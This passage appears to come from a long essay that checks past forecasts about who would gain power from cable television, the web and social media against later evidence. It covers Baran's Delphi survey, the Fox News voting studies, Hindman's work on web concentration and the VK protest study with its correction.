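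UHF was a poor test of Posner's argument, because for years few sets could receive it. A station that failed on UHF might have succeeded on cable. Cable subscribers also paid a monthly fee, a source of income that ordinary stations lacked. By the mid-1990s about 60% of the audience subscribed, so there was more demand for extra channels than his argument implied.

But Posner was right that the number of channels was not the main obstacle to new speakers. In the 1970s a survey of 644 cable operators found only 31 that leased channels for anything other than entertainment. According to Streeter, the extra channels later filled up with old films and network reruns, which were growing in number and had become cheap by the middle of the decade. Even new channels such as CNN and MTV mostly aimed at the same mass audience as the networks. Forecasters who expected extra channels to lead to minority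 programmes had overlooked the cost of making them.

### Baran's survey and the odds on two-way television

Two studies by the Institute for the Future, a Californian think tank, quantified the hopes for two-way services. The first was by Paul Baran, who had helped found the institute and co-invented packet switching, the method the internet uses to move data. He conducted a survey in 1970, and the institute published the report in December 1971. It was a form of Delphi survey, in which experts give anonymous estimates, usually over several rounds, and see the group's answers between rounds.

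*Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (Baran, 1975) describes the results of a survey on thirty possible services. According to the survey, the new industry would start in about 1980 and its sales would grow to $20 billion a year. The original report's forecasts extended to 1990. By then, only about one million American households subscribed to videotex, the main two-way information service that companies had launched in the meantime. Each household would have had to spend $20,000 a year to reach Baran's total.

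Many people now remember Baran's work for its foresight, because he and his colleagues also described home information services that closely resemble parts of the web. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011) calls one page of them "delightfully prophetic". The writer worked at the institute and was choosing favourites forty years later, which is an easier test than checking the forecast date and sum of money. The survey was right that people would want such services but at least ten years too early. Because it forecast adoption, even a correct sales figure would not have shown whether subscribers, advertisers or cable companies would gain influence.

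In *The Information Machines* (1971), a book that RAND supported, Ben Bagdikian put the chance that two-way television services would be widespread at 30% by 1980 and 51% by 1990, according to Veith. They were not widespread by either date, so the Brier scores are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.26. The average of about 0.18 is better than the 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. This is only a small success, because the two questions overlap and the second forecast was slightly worse than a coin toss. But he did much better than anyone who was sure that two-way television would be widespread by either date.

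Forecasts of ordinary one-way cable were more accurate than those of two-way services. Veith quotes a Stanford Research Institute forecast of 36 million subscribers at the end of 1985, and the total had already reached 33 million two years earlier. The Stanford researchers could see how fast existing systems were growing and were predicting more sales of something people already bought.

### The 1982 study of teletext and videotex

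The institute's second study, funded by the National Science Foundation, appeared in 1982 and covered teletext and videotex. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to a television set or a simple terminal. Videotex was two-way and let users request information, send messages or buy things. The institute expected both to spread mainly if advertisers helped to pay for them.

Two newspapers reported the study's central forecast differently. Reinhold (1982), in *Technology Could Transform*, a New York Times report, wrote that 40% of households would have two-way videotex by the end of the century. Walton (1982), in *Video Merger of Home and School Is Envisioned*, in Education Week, wrote that close to 40% would be able to use teletext by the early 1990s. Walton's version was wrong because teletext never caught on in the United States, and Reinhold's was wrong about videotex. But the Census Bureau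 found that 42% of American households had internet access in August 2000. If the forecast was about any two-way information service in the home, it was almost exactly right, though the study did not foresee that the internet would provide that service.

The rest of the study shows that it was much easier to predict how people would use the technology than whom it would empower. In 2014 the Pew Research Center compared the study's predictions with what had happened. The study correctly predicted that people would work from home, bank electronically and order music on demand, and that these systems would send a stream of information about "the preferences and behavior" of their users out of the home. It also expected that news would cover only the topics each householder liked and would no longer need to be presented "in an objective fashion".

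The study's forecasts about voters failed. They included regular electronic referendums and the possibility that videotex might end the two-party system, as networks of voters backed "maybe hundreds" of slates of candidates. Easier communication helps supporters of a small party find each other, but it does not change the rule that only the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. The forecast about the party system was based on the technology and did not take electoral rules into account.

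Videotex's designers thought of it mainly as a way to sell information, but subscribers cared more about sending messages to each other. Bell had made a similar mistake in expecting people to use the telephone for broadcasts.

### Did the mass audience survive?

By 1991 cable had spread widely, and the networks were losing viewers. Some writers expected people to choose only news that matched their interests and prejudices, until the country no longer had a common political culture. After a five-year study involving corporate planners from the three networks, Time Warner and two leading newspapers, Neuman (1991) forecast instead, in *The future of the mass audience*, that the audience would fragment only modestly and the national media would remain strong.

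Neuman gave two reasons. Making and promoting a programme costs much the same for a small audience as for a large one, so programmes for narrow interests struggle to cover their costs. People's viewing habits also change slowly. He noticed that the time companies expected the average person to spend on their new services added up to more than 24 hours a day.

The companies that paid for the research had an interest in hearing that their audience would stay, but Neuman also warned them that new ways of reaching the public would reduce the profits they made from controlling the few existing ones. He advised them to invest in programmes because he thought creators would gain bargaining power over distributors.

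Neuman was too cautious about changes in viewing. The three networks' share of the evening audience fell from about nine in ten households in the 1970s to fewer than half by the early 2000s. He was more accurate about cost and ownership. A few large companies still produced most of what people watched, partly because high production costs favoured them. His prediction about a common political culture is harder to judge, but research on Fox News suggests that a single channel could draw part of the audience away from that culture.

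### What Fox News did to the vote

Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation launched Fox News, a national channel with a conservative slant, in October 1996. The channel depended on local cable companies to carry it, and by November 2000 it was available on cable in about 20% of American towns. Similar towns often differed in whether they had it because their cable operators had made different decisions.

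In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan used voting records for 9,256 towns to compare the change in the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 in towns with and without Fox News. After allowing for the characteristics of each town and its cable system, they found that the channel's arrival was largely a matter of chance, so the comparison comes close to a natural experiment.

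Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that this amounted to about 200,000 votes nationally. That was a very small share of the total, but George W. Bush won the 2000 election by 537 votes in Florida. Estimates of the share of viewers the channel persuaded to vote Republican range from 3% to 28%, depending on who counts as a viewer. Including occasional viewers lowers the rate because the same number of extra votes is divided among more people.

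In *Bias in Cable News* (2017), Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu used channel numbers to study later elections, because most cable systems carried Fox News by then and they could no longer compare towns with and without it. People who flick through channels tend to watch those with low numbers more, and Fox News's number in each town depended largely on how the operator had arranged its channels. As a check, they looked at satellite subscribers in the same places, who had different channel numbers. These subscribers did not watch more Fox News where its cable number was low, which suggests that operators hadn't simply given it a lower number in conservative towns.

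Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican share of the vote rose by about 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then modeled how viewers choose channels and how the channels change their views. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The effect grew because more people watched and because the channel became more conservative.

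The estimate for 2.5 extra minutes is more reliable, because it rests directly on the accident of channel numbers. The totals for whole elections also depend on the model's assumptions about people who watch far more than that. Both studies show a gain for a party, which few forecasters had expected. The optimists of 1970 had expected new channels to help citizens and minorities, and Feldberg had feared that the government would use cable for propaganda. The institute came closest in its 1982 study, where it predicted news that no longer had to be objective, but it expected bulletins made to order for each household, whereas Fox News sent the same programmes to everyone.

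## The web, 1993 to 2012

The two-way information service that cable companies had promised eventually reached most American homes over the internet. Tim Berners-Lee, an engineer at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, wrote the software for the World Wide Web in 1990. Anyone with a connected computer could use it to publish pages and link them to pages on other computers. In 1993 a team at the University of Illinois released Mosaic, a browser that could show pictures and was simple enough for people with no technical training. Predictions about who would gain power soon followed. Many resembled the ones about cable, and according to *Wired Words*, a history of both episodes, enthusiasts in the 1970s and the mid-1990s used strikingly similar language.

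### 244 predictions without grades

In 2002, Book and Frontani collected 244 published predictions about the internet for Elon University, following the plan of Pool's telephone study. They searched a newspaper database for "internet" together with words such as "predict" and "forecast", and added phrases like "information superhighway" because many writers did not yet say "internet". They also drew on *Wired*, a new magazine that often hired its experts to write about each other, and on *Being Digital* (1995) by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT. They set out to cover 1993 to 1995, but their appendix includes some predictions from as early as 1990.

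The internet predictions fell into Pool's four types in much the same mix as the telephone predictions, with somewhat more about how people would use the technology. The internet forecasters wrote less about economics than the telephone forecasters had, and more about the free exchange of ideas. Most had a stake in the industry, though many were not engineers.

Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions as right or wrong, because most forecasters had worded them in ways that could not be measured. Negroponte, for example, predicted that software agents would search the web and assemble a personal newspaper for each user. Some people did get such a newspaper, but he had not said how many would.

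Although they had declined to grade the forecasts, they concluded that the successful predictions far outweighed what the forecasters had missed, and they called the journalists who doubted the internet wrong. One of those doubters, the astronomer Clifford Stoll, wrote in Newsweek in 1995 that "no computer network will change the way government works". Stoll was wrong to scoff at buying books and airline tickets online, but his claim about government is as hard to test as the enthusiasts' claims.

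A few of the predictions about power are clear enough to judge roughly. The journalist Daniel Max wrote in the Guardian in January 1995 that the "controllers of information" (censors, editors and studio executives) would disappear, and that anyone online could publish, read and comment. The second prediction came true, but editors and censors did not disappear.

In 1992 Michael Dertouzos, who ran MIT's computer science laboratory, said that people in China and Iraq were talking to Americans without their governments knowing, and that national boundaries might lose their meaning. He may have been right about 1992, but his forecast was wrong, because China went on to build one of the most thorough systems of online surveillance in the world.

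Bill Gates, the head of Microsoft, said in 1994 that smaller companies would write most of the software for the information highway. He was probably right if we count programs but wrong if we count users, partly because of his own company. Microsoft began giving away a web browser with Windows, and by the early 2000s more than nine in ten people online used it. Marc Andreessen, who had worked on Mosaic and then co-founded Netscape, the leading browser company, said in 1995 that he did not see "a Netscape-controlled future for the Net", and Netscape did not come to control it.

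Esther Dyson, an investor and newsletter publisher, probably came closest to predicting what happened. She wrote in 1995 that companies would give content away to attract attention and sell something else, that creators would have to fight for attention, and that leaders such as Microsoft would keep winning because they could use almost free content to sell other products. Google later used roughly this model to sell advertising.

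### The forecasts with numbers

Some forecasters gave a number and a date, mostly for how many people would be online. The table compares three of these forecasts with later counts by the US Commerce Department, the International Telecommunication Union and Internet World Stats, a website that compiles user numbers.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Vinton Cerf, 1992: 100 million Americans online by the end of the decade | 116.5 million in August 2000 |
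| Cerf, 1994: 300 million users worldwide by the end of the decade | About 250 to 280 million at the end of 1999, and 360 to 410 million a year later |
| Negroponte, 1995: 1 billion users by 2000 | The same 360 to 410 million; the total reached 1 billion in about 2005 |

Cerf had helped design the internet's basic protocols and could watch the number of connected computers grow, from 10,000 in 1987 to 100,000 in 1989. His second forecast looked doubtful for a while. In April 1998 the world total was at most 110 million, according to an internet survey firm cited in *Reinventing Universal Broadcasting* (Hargittai, 1998). Negroponte called his number a guess.

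Forecasts about shopping were less accurate. Dave Chalk, an industry commentator, expected online shops to take 5% of all retail purchases by the end of the decade, which he thought was a cautious estimate. In 2007 the share in Europe was still 4%, according to openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, an extract from a 2012 book by the media scholar James Curran and two colleagues.

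Cerf's forecasts of how many people would come online were good, but those 400 million people could have come online with ten thousand companies competing to guide them or with only one.

### Barlow and Gilder

In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* to protest a new American law on indecent material online. "You have no sovereignty where we gather," he told the world's governments, adding that they had no means of enforcement that people online needed to fear. He promised a world that all could enter regardless of wealth or birth.

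Barlow was wrong about governments' ability to enforce rules on the internet. Curran describes how, by 2012, authoritarian governments were licensing internet providers and websites, blocking blacklisted addresses and monitoring what people did online. Barlow's own cause also depended on government, because American internet users owed much of their freedom to speak to the Supreme Court, which struck down the indecency rules in 1997.

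Barlow had made a more accurate forecast two years earlier. In April 1994 he warned in Wired that the American government might soon be able to log the time, origin and recipient of every call and e-mail automatically, without a warrant. He was criticizing a plan to give the government keys to encrypted telephones. That plan failed, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the National Security Agency had collected such records of Americans' calls in bulk, and of their e-mails until 2011. Barlow's 1994 warning was about what a particular agency wanted and could do, rather than the nature of cyberspace, his subject in 1996.

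George Gilder, a writer on technology and economics, argued in *Life After Television* (1990) that networked computers would replace television, which he called a tool of tyrants, and that individuals would gain the power broadcasters lost. In 1993 he told Wired that "the future is dumb networks", meaning networks that only move data while the attached devices do the processing.

Gilder's forecast was technically sound, since the internet does work largely that way. But he assumed that ordinary users would own the intelligent devices. Many of the most important ones ended up in data centres owned by a few companies, which used the open network to reach everybody.

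### People who expected control

Todd Lappin, a journalism student at Berkeley, pointed out in Wired in 1995 that radio had started as an interactive medium run by its users. His article, much of which Elon University reprints, opens with a hopeful passage about a new means of communication that sounds like a 1990s politician but is Herbert Hoover talking about radio in 1924. Lappin feared that in a decade or so mass marketers would have taken over the web too, and that "interacting" would mean ordering films and shopping through a box on the television.

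Lappin was right about the marketers but wrong that interaction would disappear. Users went on writing, arguing and posting in enormous numbers, and companies sold advertising beside what they posted. He had also allowed that the web might be the right technology where radio had not been.

Eszter Hargittai, a researcher at Princeton University, extended the comparison with radio in 1998. American amateur radio operators lost much of their access to the airwaves after the Titanic sank in 1912, when newspapers and the public partly blamed their interference for the disaster. She wondered whether false information or hackers might cause a similar disaster online and lead to hasty regulation. She also thought that private companies could quietly limit which sites people found. Yahoo!'s staff chose the sites for its popular directory by hand, GeoCities chose which of its 1.6 million members' home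 pages to feature, and filtering software could hide pages without readers knowing.

No single disaster closed the American web to amateurs. Hargittai named the wrong gatekeepers, since Google soon overtook Yahoo!'s directory and GeoCities closed its American service in 2009. But she had identified the kind of company that would matter, one that sorts what others publish. She also saw an important difference from radio. Because the American government had paid for the early network, computers on it shared a common protocol before businesses arrived, so any computer could reach any other.

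In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the law professor Lawrence Lessig predicted that "left to itself, cyberspace will become a perfect tool of control." Laws were hard to enforce on the early web because a site could not easily tell who its visitors were, how old they were or which country they lived in. Lessig pointed out that this was a feature of the software and that programmers could change it. He expected businesses to pay for tools that identified their customers, and governments could then require companies to use those tools.

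An early test of his argument came in 2000, when a French court ordered Yahoo! to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, after experts advised that the company could work out where most of them lived. But Lessig expected people to carry digital certificates proving who they were, and few did. Companies instead identified them through accounts, tracking files and network addresses. The word "perfect" was also too strong, since millions of people were copying music without permission within a year or two of the book's publication.

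Critics of corporate ownership expected much the same result for different reasons. Mitch Kapor, Barlow's co-founder at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned in 1993 that "mega-corporations" would determine how networks were used, with content coming from a chosen set of providers. Lawrence Grossman, a former president of NBC News, described the critics' fear of "a shrinking oligopoly of powerful corporate interests" in a 1995 book that Elon University excerpts.

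The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued in the 1980s that computers would mostly strengthen organisations that were already powerful. In 1997 he added that enthusiasts such as Gilder justified freedoms by talking about individuals but claimed them for giant companies. Herbert Schiller, who had studied media ownership for decades, objected that Washington was handing a publicly funded network to private companies, which would use it to sell things, as they had used radio and television.

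They were right that large companies would gain, though they expected the gains to go to companies that were already large. But Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004. In January 2000 AOL, the largest American internet provider, agreed to buy the media company Time Warner. Schiller had feared this sort of combination, but the merged company lost nearly $100 billion in 2002. Kapor was also wrong about the barrier, because people could publish without anyone choosing them first.

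### Concentration without a gate

The web did not need the scarce frequencies or costly studios of radio and television, so Berners-Lee had some reason to write in 1991 that "there is no top to the Web". Hindman quotes the line in *The Internet Trap* (2018) to contrast it with how the web turned out.

According to The New Atlantis' *The True Face of Digital Democracy* (2009), users who did not already know a site's address could reach it only through a link from another site or through a search engine, and most search engines ranked sites by counting the links to them. Suppose two new blogs are equally good, but by luck one has two links and the other has one. A reader who follows one of these links at random reaches the first blog two times out of three. If that reader then starts a page and links to it, the first blog has three links to the other's one, and the next reader reaches it three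 times out of four. The search engine also lists it higher, so more people see it and link to it. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert showed that networks growing in this way develop a power-law distribution of links.

In such a distribution, a site's traffic falls with its rank according to a fixed exponent. Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, fitted a curve of this kind to the 254,661 most visited domains in his 2023 data and estimated an exponent of −1.19:

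Visits to the site in place p = visits to the top site × p^−1.19

If the top site gets 1,000 visits a day, the second gets 1,000 × 2^−1.19 = 438 and the third gets 271. The next seven get 192, 147, 119, 99, 84, 73 and 65. If these ten were the whole market, the first would have 40% of the visits and the first three 69%. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index would be about 2,200, compared with 1,000 for ten equal sites. The hundredth site gets about four visits a day. The owner of the site in 100,000th place is free to publish but gets only one visit every two and a half years.

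Traffic on the real web is less concentrated at the very top than the fitted curve implies. In Xavier's data, google.com had 85.7 billion visits a month, about a fifth of the curve's value for the top site. His best estimate is that about 3,000 of the 354 million registered domains receive half of all visits. Under his most cautious assumptions the figure is about 60,000, still a very small share.

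Matthew Hindman, a political scientist, thinks links are only part of the explanation, and that large sites win mainly because they can afford to be better. In early 2000 Google tested showing some users more than ten results per search. Searches fell by more than 20% in the group that saw thirty, because the pages loaded more slowly. Pages with 25 results took 0.9 seconds to load instead of 0.4, and users gradually came back less often. They did not return to their old habits immediately when the test ended.

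Small differences like this compound. If two sites start with 1,000 visitors each, and one grows by 2% a month and the other by 1%, the first has more than three times as many after ten years. Google spent billions on data centres, cables and its own browser, partly to make its pages faster. A rival with few users has little revenue to pay for the same things, and each of its visitors is worth less to advertisers. Large sites also have more data for personalising pages. Negroponte's personal newspaper ended up favouring companies with money, staff and an existing audience, although many people had expected personalisation to help small publishers.

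### What Hindman counted

Hindman had been measuring this since the early 2000s. As a doctoral fellow at Harvard, he showed that most sites linked to only a handful of others, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Does the Web Democratize Politics?*. For *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009), he and his team started from 12 lists of 200 political sites returned by search engines. They used software to follow links three steps outwards and download about three million pages. They then identified the political pages, counted the links between sites, and found that the links followed a power law.

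Because links don't measure readership, the research also used traffic data from the company Hitwise. Hindman concluded that a few successful sites dominated both links and traffic. Online news audiences were concentrated on the top twenty outlets. Smith (2010), in a review of the book, reports that political websites received only 0.12% of web traffic, compared with 10.5% for pornographic ones.

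News audiences were more concentrated online than in print. Papers such as the New York Times and the Washington Post had about two and a half times the audience share online that they had in print, according to a figure from Hindman cited in The New Atlantis. Some of this probably came from readers having more choice, since someone in a town with one local paper could now read the Times. Readers may have been better off while local papers lost ground. The bloggers who attracted large audiences were mostly professors, lawyers and professional journalists.

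Some critics objected that the web was too young for such conclusions. Hindman's later figures are fairly good evidence against that objection. *The Internet Trap* reports that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Yahoo! received a third of all web visits. By mid-2016 Google and Facebook together had more than 73% of American digital advertising, an industry worth $60 billion a year. The ten largest digital companies had taken about three quarters of the money since at least the mid-1990s, so advertising revenue was already concentrated when Barlow and Gilder were writing.

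### Curran's comparison with the 1990s

Curran compared forecasts from the 1990s with what had happened by about 2011. The forecasts about journalism were bold. Philip Elmer-DeWitt wrote in 1994 that anyone with a computer and a modem could be "his own reporter, editor and publisher". Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned newspapers and Fox News, said in 2006 that power was moving from editors, chief executives and proprietors to bloggers and other users.

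Curran's evidence, much of it from the Pew Research Center, suggests the opposite. In 2010 the top 7% of American news and information sites received 80% of the traffic. Established news organisations controlled 67% of those top sites, and only 14% were online-only operations with mostly original reporting. In Britain, 79% of internet users in 2008 had not read a blog in the previous three months. Another study tracked Google and Yahoo! results on five major public issues and found no alternative news site on the first page.

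But the established organisations were not doing well either. According to Curran's figures in openDemocracy, the number of journalists fell by 26% in the United States between 2000 and 2009, and by between 27% and 33% in mainstream British journalism from 2001 to 2010, largely because advertisers were leaving. Curran saw old media companies extending their control to a new medium. They kept most of the news audience, but by 2016 two search and social media companies had most of the digital advertising money. Murdoch was therefore right about the direction of change but wrong about who would benefit.

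Forecasters had expected the web to let small firms compete equally with large ones. But between 1997 and 2007, the four largest chains' share of sales at American computer and software shops rose from 35% to 73%. Large chains were growing in other kinds of retail too, so the web may not have caused this concentration, but it did not prevent it.

A third group had expected the web to bring global understanding. But only 30% of the world's population was online in 2011, and most people could not read one another's languages. Racists could also find each other online, and Stormfront, a white supremacist site, had 52,566 active users in 2005.

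Curran argues that most of the prophets went wrong by reasoning from the internet's technical features, such as its low cost and global reach, and forgetting about the society that would use it. That is a fair criticism of Barlow and Gilder, but Curran goes too far when he concludes that society influenced the internet more than the internet influenced society. Technical features also helped a few companies to serve everybody, because anyone could count links and pages cost almost nothing to copy. The prophets, who focused on features that spread power, overlooked how these could concentrate it.

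### Search and advertising since then

Search is still close to a monopoly. In Xavier's 2023 data, google.com had 79% of visits to search sites, China's Baidu had 4.7% and Russia's Yandex had 3.0%. The 79% slightly overstates Google's share of search because it includes visits to some of its other services. That share alone adds more than 6,200 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. In most of the other industries he examined, the leading domain had no more than 15% of the traffic.

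Amazon, Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, took an estimated 58.8% of all American advertising spending in 2025, according to the research firm Emarketer, quoted in PPC Land's *Gmail alone beats 300,000 sites as Alphabet takes 35% of desktop time*. The total includes television, print and billboards.

Lazer, Ozturan and colleagues (2026), in *How Americans Spend Their Time Online*, measured attention more directly. They asked 4,608 Americans to install software that recorded their browsing between June 2024 and December 2025. Ten platforms took about half of all the time, and companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, took 35%. News sites took 2.5%, slightly less than chatbots such as ChatGPT. The sample covers only browsing on personal computers outside work. A study of phones would probably show a larger share for messaging and TikTok.

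Gmail took the largest share of the time, 16.4%. The average participant spent longer on it than on the bottom 300,000 sites combined. Northeastern University's *Gmail first, everything else later* (2026) quotes David Lazer on why big sites stay big: "You get bigger by being big." Still, people reading e-mail are mostly paying attention to friends and colleagues. Google owns the channel and could misuse it, but it has much less control over who reaches people there than it does in search results or YouTube's recommendations.

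How strongly a guide concentrates attention also depends on how it works. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) finds that Google's referrals to websites are about 3.5 times as concentrated as ChatGPT's. Among the hundred or so biggest destinations, they are a little under twice as concentrated. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions each service receives rather than how it chooses sites.

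### Benkler's reply

In *The Wealth of Networks* (2006), published after the first counts of links had appeared, the law professor Yochai Benkler answered the argument about concentration. He thought the web was never going to make all sites equal, and that critics should compare it with the mass media it was joining, in which a handful of companies spoke and nearly everyone else listened.

He also argued that a power law for the whole web hides smaller clusters of sites on the same subject, within which many sites get a moderate amount of attention. The clusters connect, so a good observation on an obscure site can pass to a better-known one in the same field and then to a site with a national audience. In October 2004 Sinclair, a company with 62 television stations, planned to show a film attacking John Kerry, the Democratic presidential candidate, shortly before the election. Bloggers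 organised a boycott of the stations' local advertisers. Sinclair's share price fell, and the company dropped its plan to broadcast the film in full.

Hindman's data count against the point about clusters, because a small set of sites dominated each political subject he looked at. *The Myth of Digital Democracy, by Matthew Hindman*, a blog post about the book and its reviews, quotes the book's last sentence, in which Hindman grants that speaking may be easier online but adds that "it remains difficult to be heard". The route Benkler described did exist, but a small site's story usually needed a popular blogger to notice it, and popular bloggers were rarely ordinary citizens.

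Benkler's choice of comparison has held up better. If we group the Northeastern data by owner, the five largest companies add about 1,360 to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, roughly half the figure for America's three television networks in the 1970s. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers all desktop browsing and the second only evening viewing. A company that ranks other people's pages also affects far more speakers than a network that fills its own schedule. But in 1975 a person had almost no way to reach a national audience without permission from an editor or a station, and by 2004 a few bloggers could make a broadcaster change its plans.

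Benkler wrongly expected a mixture of commercial, non-profit and volunteer publishers to replace what he called the industrial model of media. Volunteers did produce a great deal, including Wikipedia, which still receives more than half the traffic to the world's online encyclopedias and dictionaries. But most of the money went to companies that published little of their own. His argument also relied on people choosing for themselves which sites to link to, and by 2012 many were sharing links on Facebook, whose software determined who would see them.

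## Social media, 2009 to 2026

On Facebook and Twitter an ordinary user could send a message to hundreds of acquaintances at once, and each of them could pass it on. In 2009 this began to look like a source of political power. Ten thousand people protested against Moldova's Communist government that spring, and in June crowds marched in Tehran against the official result of a presidential election. Journalists called both events Twitter revolutions. The US State Department asked Twitter to postpone maintenance so that Iranians could keep using it, and a former American national-security adviser wanted the company nominated for the Nobel Peace Prize. Early in 2011 protesters brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt.

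Three writers argued about who would gain. Clay Shirky taught new media at New York University and had written *Here Comes Everybody* (2008), a popular book on how people organise online. Evgeny Morozov, from Belarus, had spent several years training activists in the former Soviet Union to blog. Malcolm Gladwell wrote for the New Yorker.

### What Shirky, Morozov and Gladwell expected

Shirky's main example was older than either platform. In January 2001 the Philippine Congress voted to set aside evidence against President Joseph Estrada, and Filipinos forwarded text messages telling one another to gather on a Manila avenue in black. They sent almost seven million messages that week, over a million people came, and Estrada lost office within days. Strangers usually can't act together as a company or government does, because nobody gives them orders and each person has to find out what the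 others intend. Shirky (2011), in *The Political Power of Social Media*, argued that cheap messages make this much easier, so larger and looser groups could do what only formal organisations had managed before.

Shirky took his explanation of why people join protests from Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist who studied the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989. In her account, a few people protest, and if the police do nothing, onlookers learn that protesting is safer than they thought and some of them come the next week. If the police hesitate again when they face the larger crowd, more people join. He thought social media helped protesters whatever the police did, because pictures of a quiet response would encourage onlookers and pictures of a violent one would cause outrage abroad.

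Morozov (2009), in *How dictators watch us on the web*, described a case in which social media helped the police. After the Belarusian election of 2006, young people used a blogging site to arrange small stunts in Minsk, such as eating ice cream together. The police read the same site, sometimes arrived first, and used the protesters' own photographs to identify them. Soon only hardened activists came. Morozov had once believed in this kind of activism and worked on Western-funded internet projects from 2006 to 2008, but he quit because they sometimes seemed to hurt the causes they promoted. He now expected states to gain from cheap surveillance and propaganda. Where a state did lose power, he thought it would often go to groups "nastier than the regime".

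Shirky also partly changed his mind. In *The net advantage*, his reply to Morozov, he wrote "I stand corrected" and accepted that he had described what protesters could do but not how governments would respond. He still expected a net advantage for uprisings against authoritarian governments, and he called the Tehran protests "a key test". The Iranian government crushed them, and by early 2011 Shirky counted them among the failures. He now forecast change over "years and decades", which was a sensible revision but made his forecast much harder to prove wrong.

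Gladwell (2010), in *Small Change*, doubted that protesters would gain much from social media. He relied on the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign in which hundreds of volunteers went to Mississippi to register black voters. Within days of their arrival, kidnappers murdered three of them, and a quarter of the volunteers dropped out. McAdam found that those who stayed were no more devoted to the cause than those who left, but far more likely to have close friends in the campaign.

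Gladwell concluded that dangerous activism depends on strong ties, while Facebook and Twitter connect acquaintances, who will do only easy things for each other. The largest Facebook page for Darfur had 1,282,339 members, who had given an average of nine cents each, or about $115,000 in all. He also thought that a movement needs a hierarchy to choose its strategy and settle quarrels. Unlike the other two, he did not change his view. When crowds filled Cairo four months later, he wrote that people with a grievance will always find ways to communicate. In *From Innovation to Revolution* (2011), an exchange with Shirky, he argued that a new means of communication makes a difference only if it solves a real problem.

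| Forecaster | Expected winner | The forecast in a form we can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shirky | Loosely organised protesters | Where more people use social media, more people will protest, and over decades governments will become more accountable |
| Morozov | The state, and extremists | Governments will use social media to find and discredit opponents, and undemocratic groups will often gain where governments weaken |
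| Gladwell | Whoever already holds power | People linked mainly online will seldom take risks together, and movements without a hierarchy will not win lasting change |

All three argued mostly from cases, and Shirky complained of "dueling anecdotes". In the comments under Crooked Timber's *Blogs, Bullets and Bullshit* (2010), one commenter defended using anecdotes until academics had settled the matter. Another replied that it was better to say nothing than to draw sweeping conclusions from so little data, because lives and American foreign policy might depend on them. The best data came from Russia about ten years later.

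### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Pavel Durov launched VK, a Russian counterpart of Facebook, in October 2006, the year he graduated from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students through the university's online forum and approved each account himself. Their friends and relatives at home joined next. Cities that happened to have sent many students to the university while Durov was there therefore got VK early, and they still had more users in 2011.

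Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2020), in *Social Media and Protest Participation*, used this accident as a natural experiment. In December 2011 Russians in many cities protested against fraud in the parliamentary election. The three economists compared 625 cities, allowing for how many students each had sent to the university in the years before and after Durov's five-year cohort. In simplified form, their method has two steps:

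log(VK users) = π × log(students in Durov's cohort) + controls

Protest = β × log(VK users, as predicted by the first equation) + controls

They estimated that 10% more VK users made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely on the first weekend after the election and raised the number of protesters by 19%. In their introduction they count 133 cities with a protest, or 21%, but the average in their data tables is 13.4%. The increase is about a fifth of the average chance if the first figure is right and about a third if the second is. As a check, they tested whether VK use in 2011 predicted protests in three earlier periods: the last Soviet years, 1997 to 2002, and 2005. It did not predict protests in any of them, so cities with many users had not simply always been more prone to protest.

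Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova later discovered that a coding error had cut short the coordinates of 58 cities and distorted two controls, the distances to Moscow and Saint Petersburg. With the correct distances, students in Durov's cohort barely predicted VK use. The F-statistic, which measures the strength of that first step and should be around 10 or more, fell from 10.97 to 0.70. In *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"*, Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023) explain that the two corrected distances are almost perfectly correlated, which makes it hard to include both in the regression. Keeping only one, or replacing both with driving distances, restores the original findings.

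Their explanation is plausible, though one of their arguments for it is weak. They show that adding random noise to one of the distances also restores the result. But noise weakens any control, so this would have happened even if the two distances together had measured something that mattered, such as how much closer a city is to Saint Petersburg than to Moscow. It is more reassuring that cities with more students in Durov's cohort still had more protests after the correction. The direction of the effect looks fairly reliable, but its size does not, because a plain comparison of cities by VK use gives only about 0.6 points for 10% more users, a small fraction of the headline figure.

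Shirky had written that "access to information is far less important, politically, than access to conversation", and the Russian results support him. VK helped people who were already angry to find each other, but it did not turn people against the government. Cities with more users gave the government a higher share of the vote in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and weeks before the 2011 election people there were less likely to say that they would protest. VK's effect on protests was larger in big cities, where meeting up takes more planning, and it appeared only above a certain number of users. Protests were smaller where users were divided between VK and Facebook and could not all see the same messages.

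So protesters and the government both gained from the same platform, as police and criminals had both gained from the telephone. *Facebook Causes Protests* (2019) supports the result on protest across many more countries, using the dates when Facebook became available in different languages.

Gladwell was therefore wrong that social media would do little for risky protest. The history of VK suggests that his mistake was to treat online ties as weak. VK spread from students to their friends and families, so it also connected people who had strong ties. A person who sees on such a platform that a close friend is going to a demonstration has the kind of encouragement that McAdam found in Mississippi.

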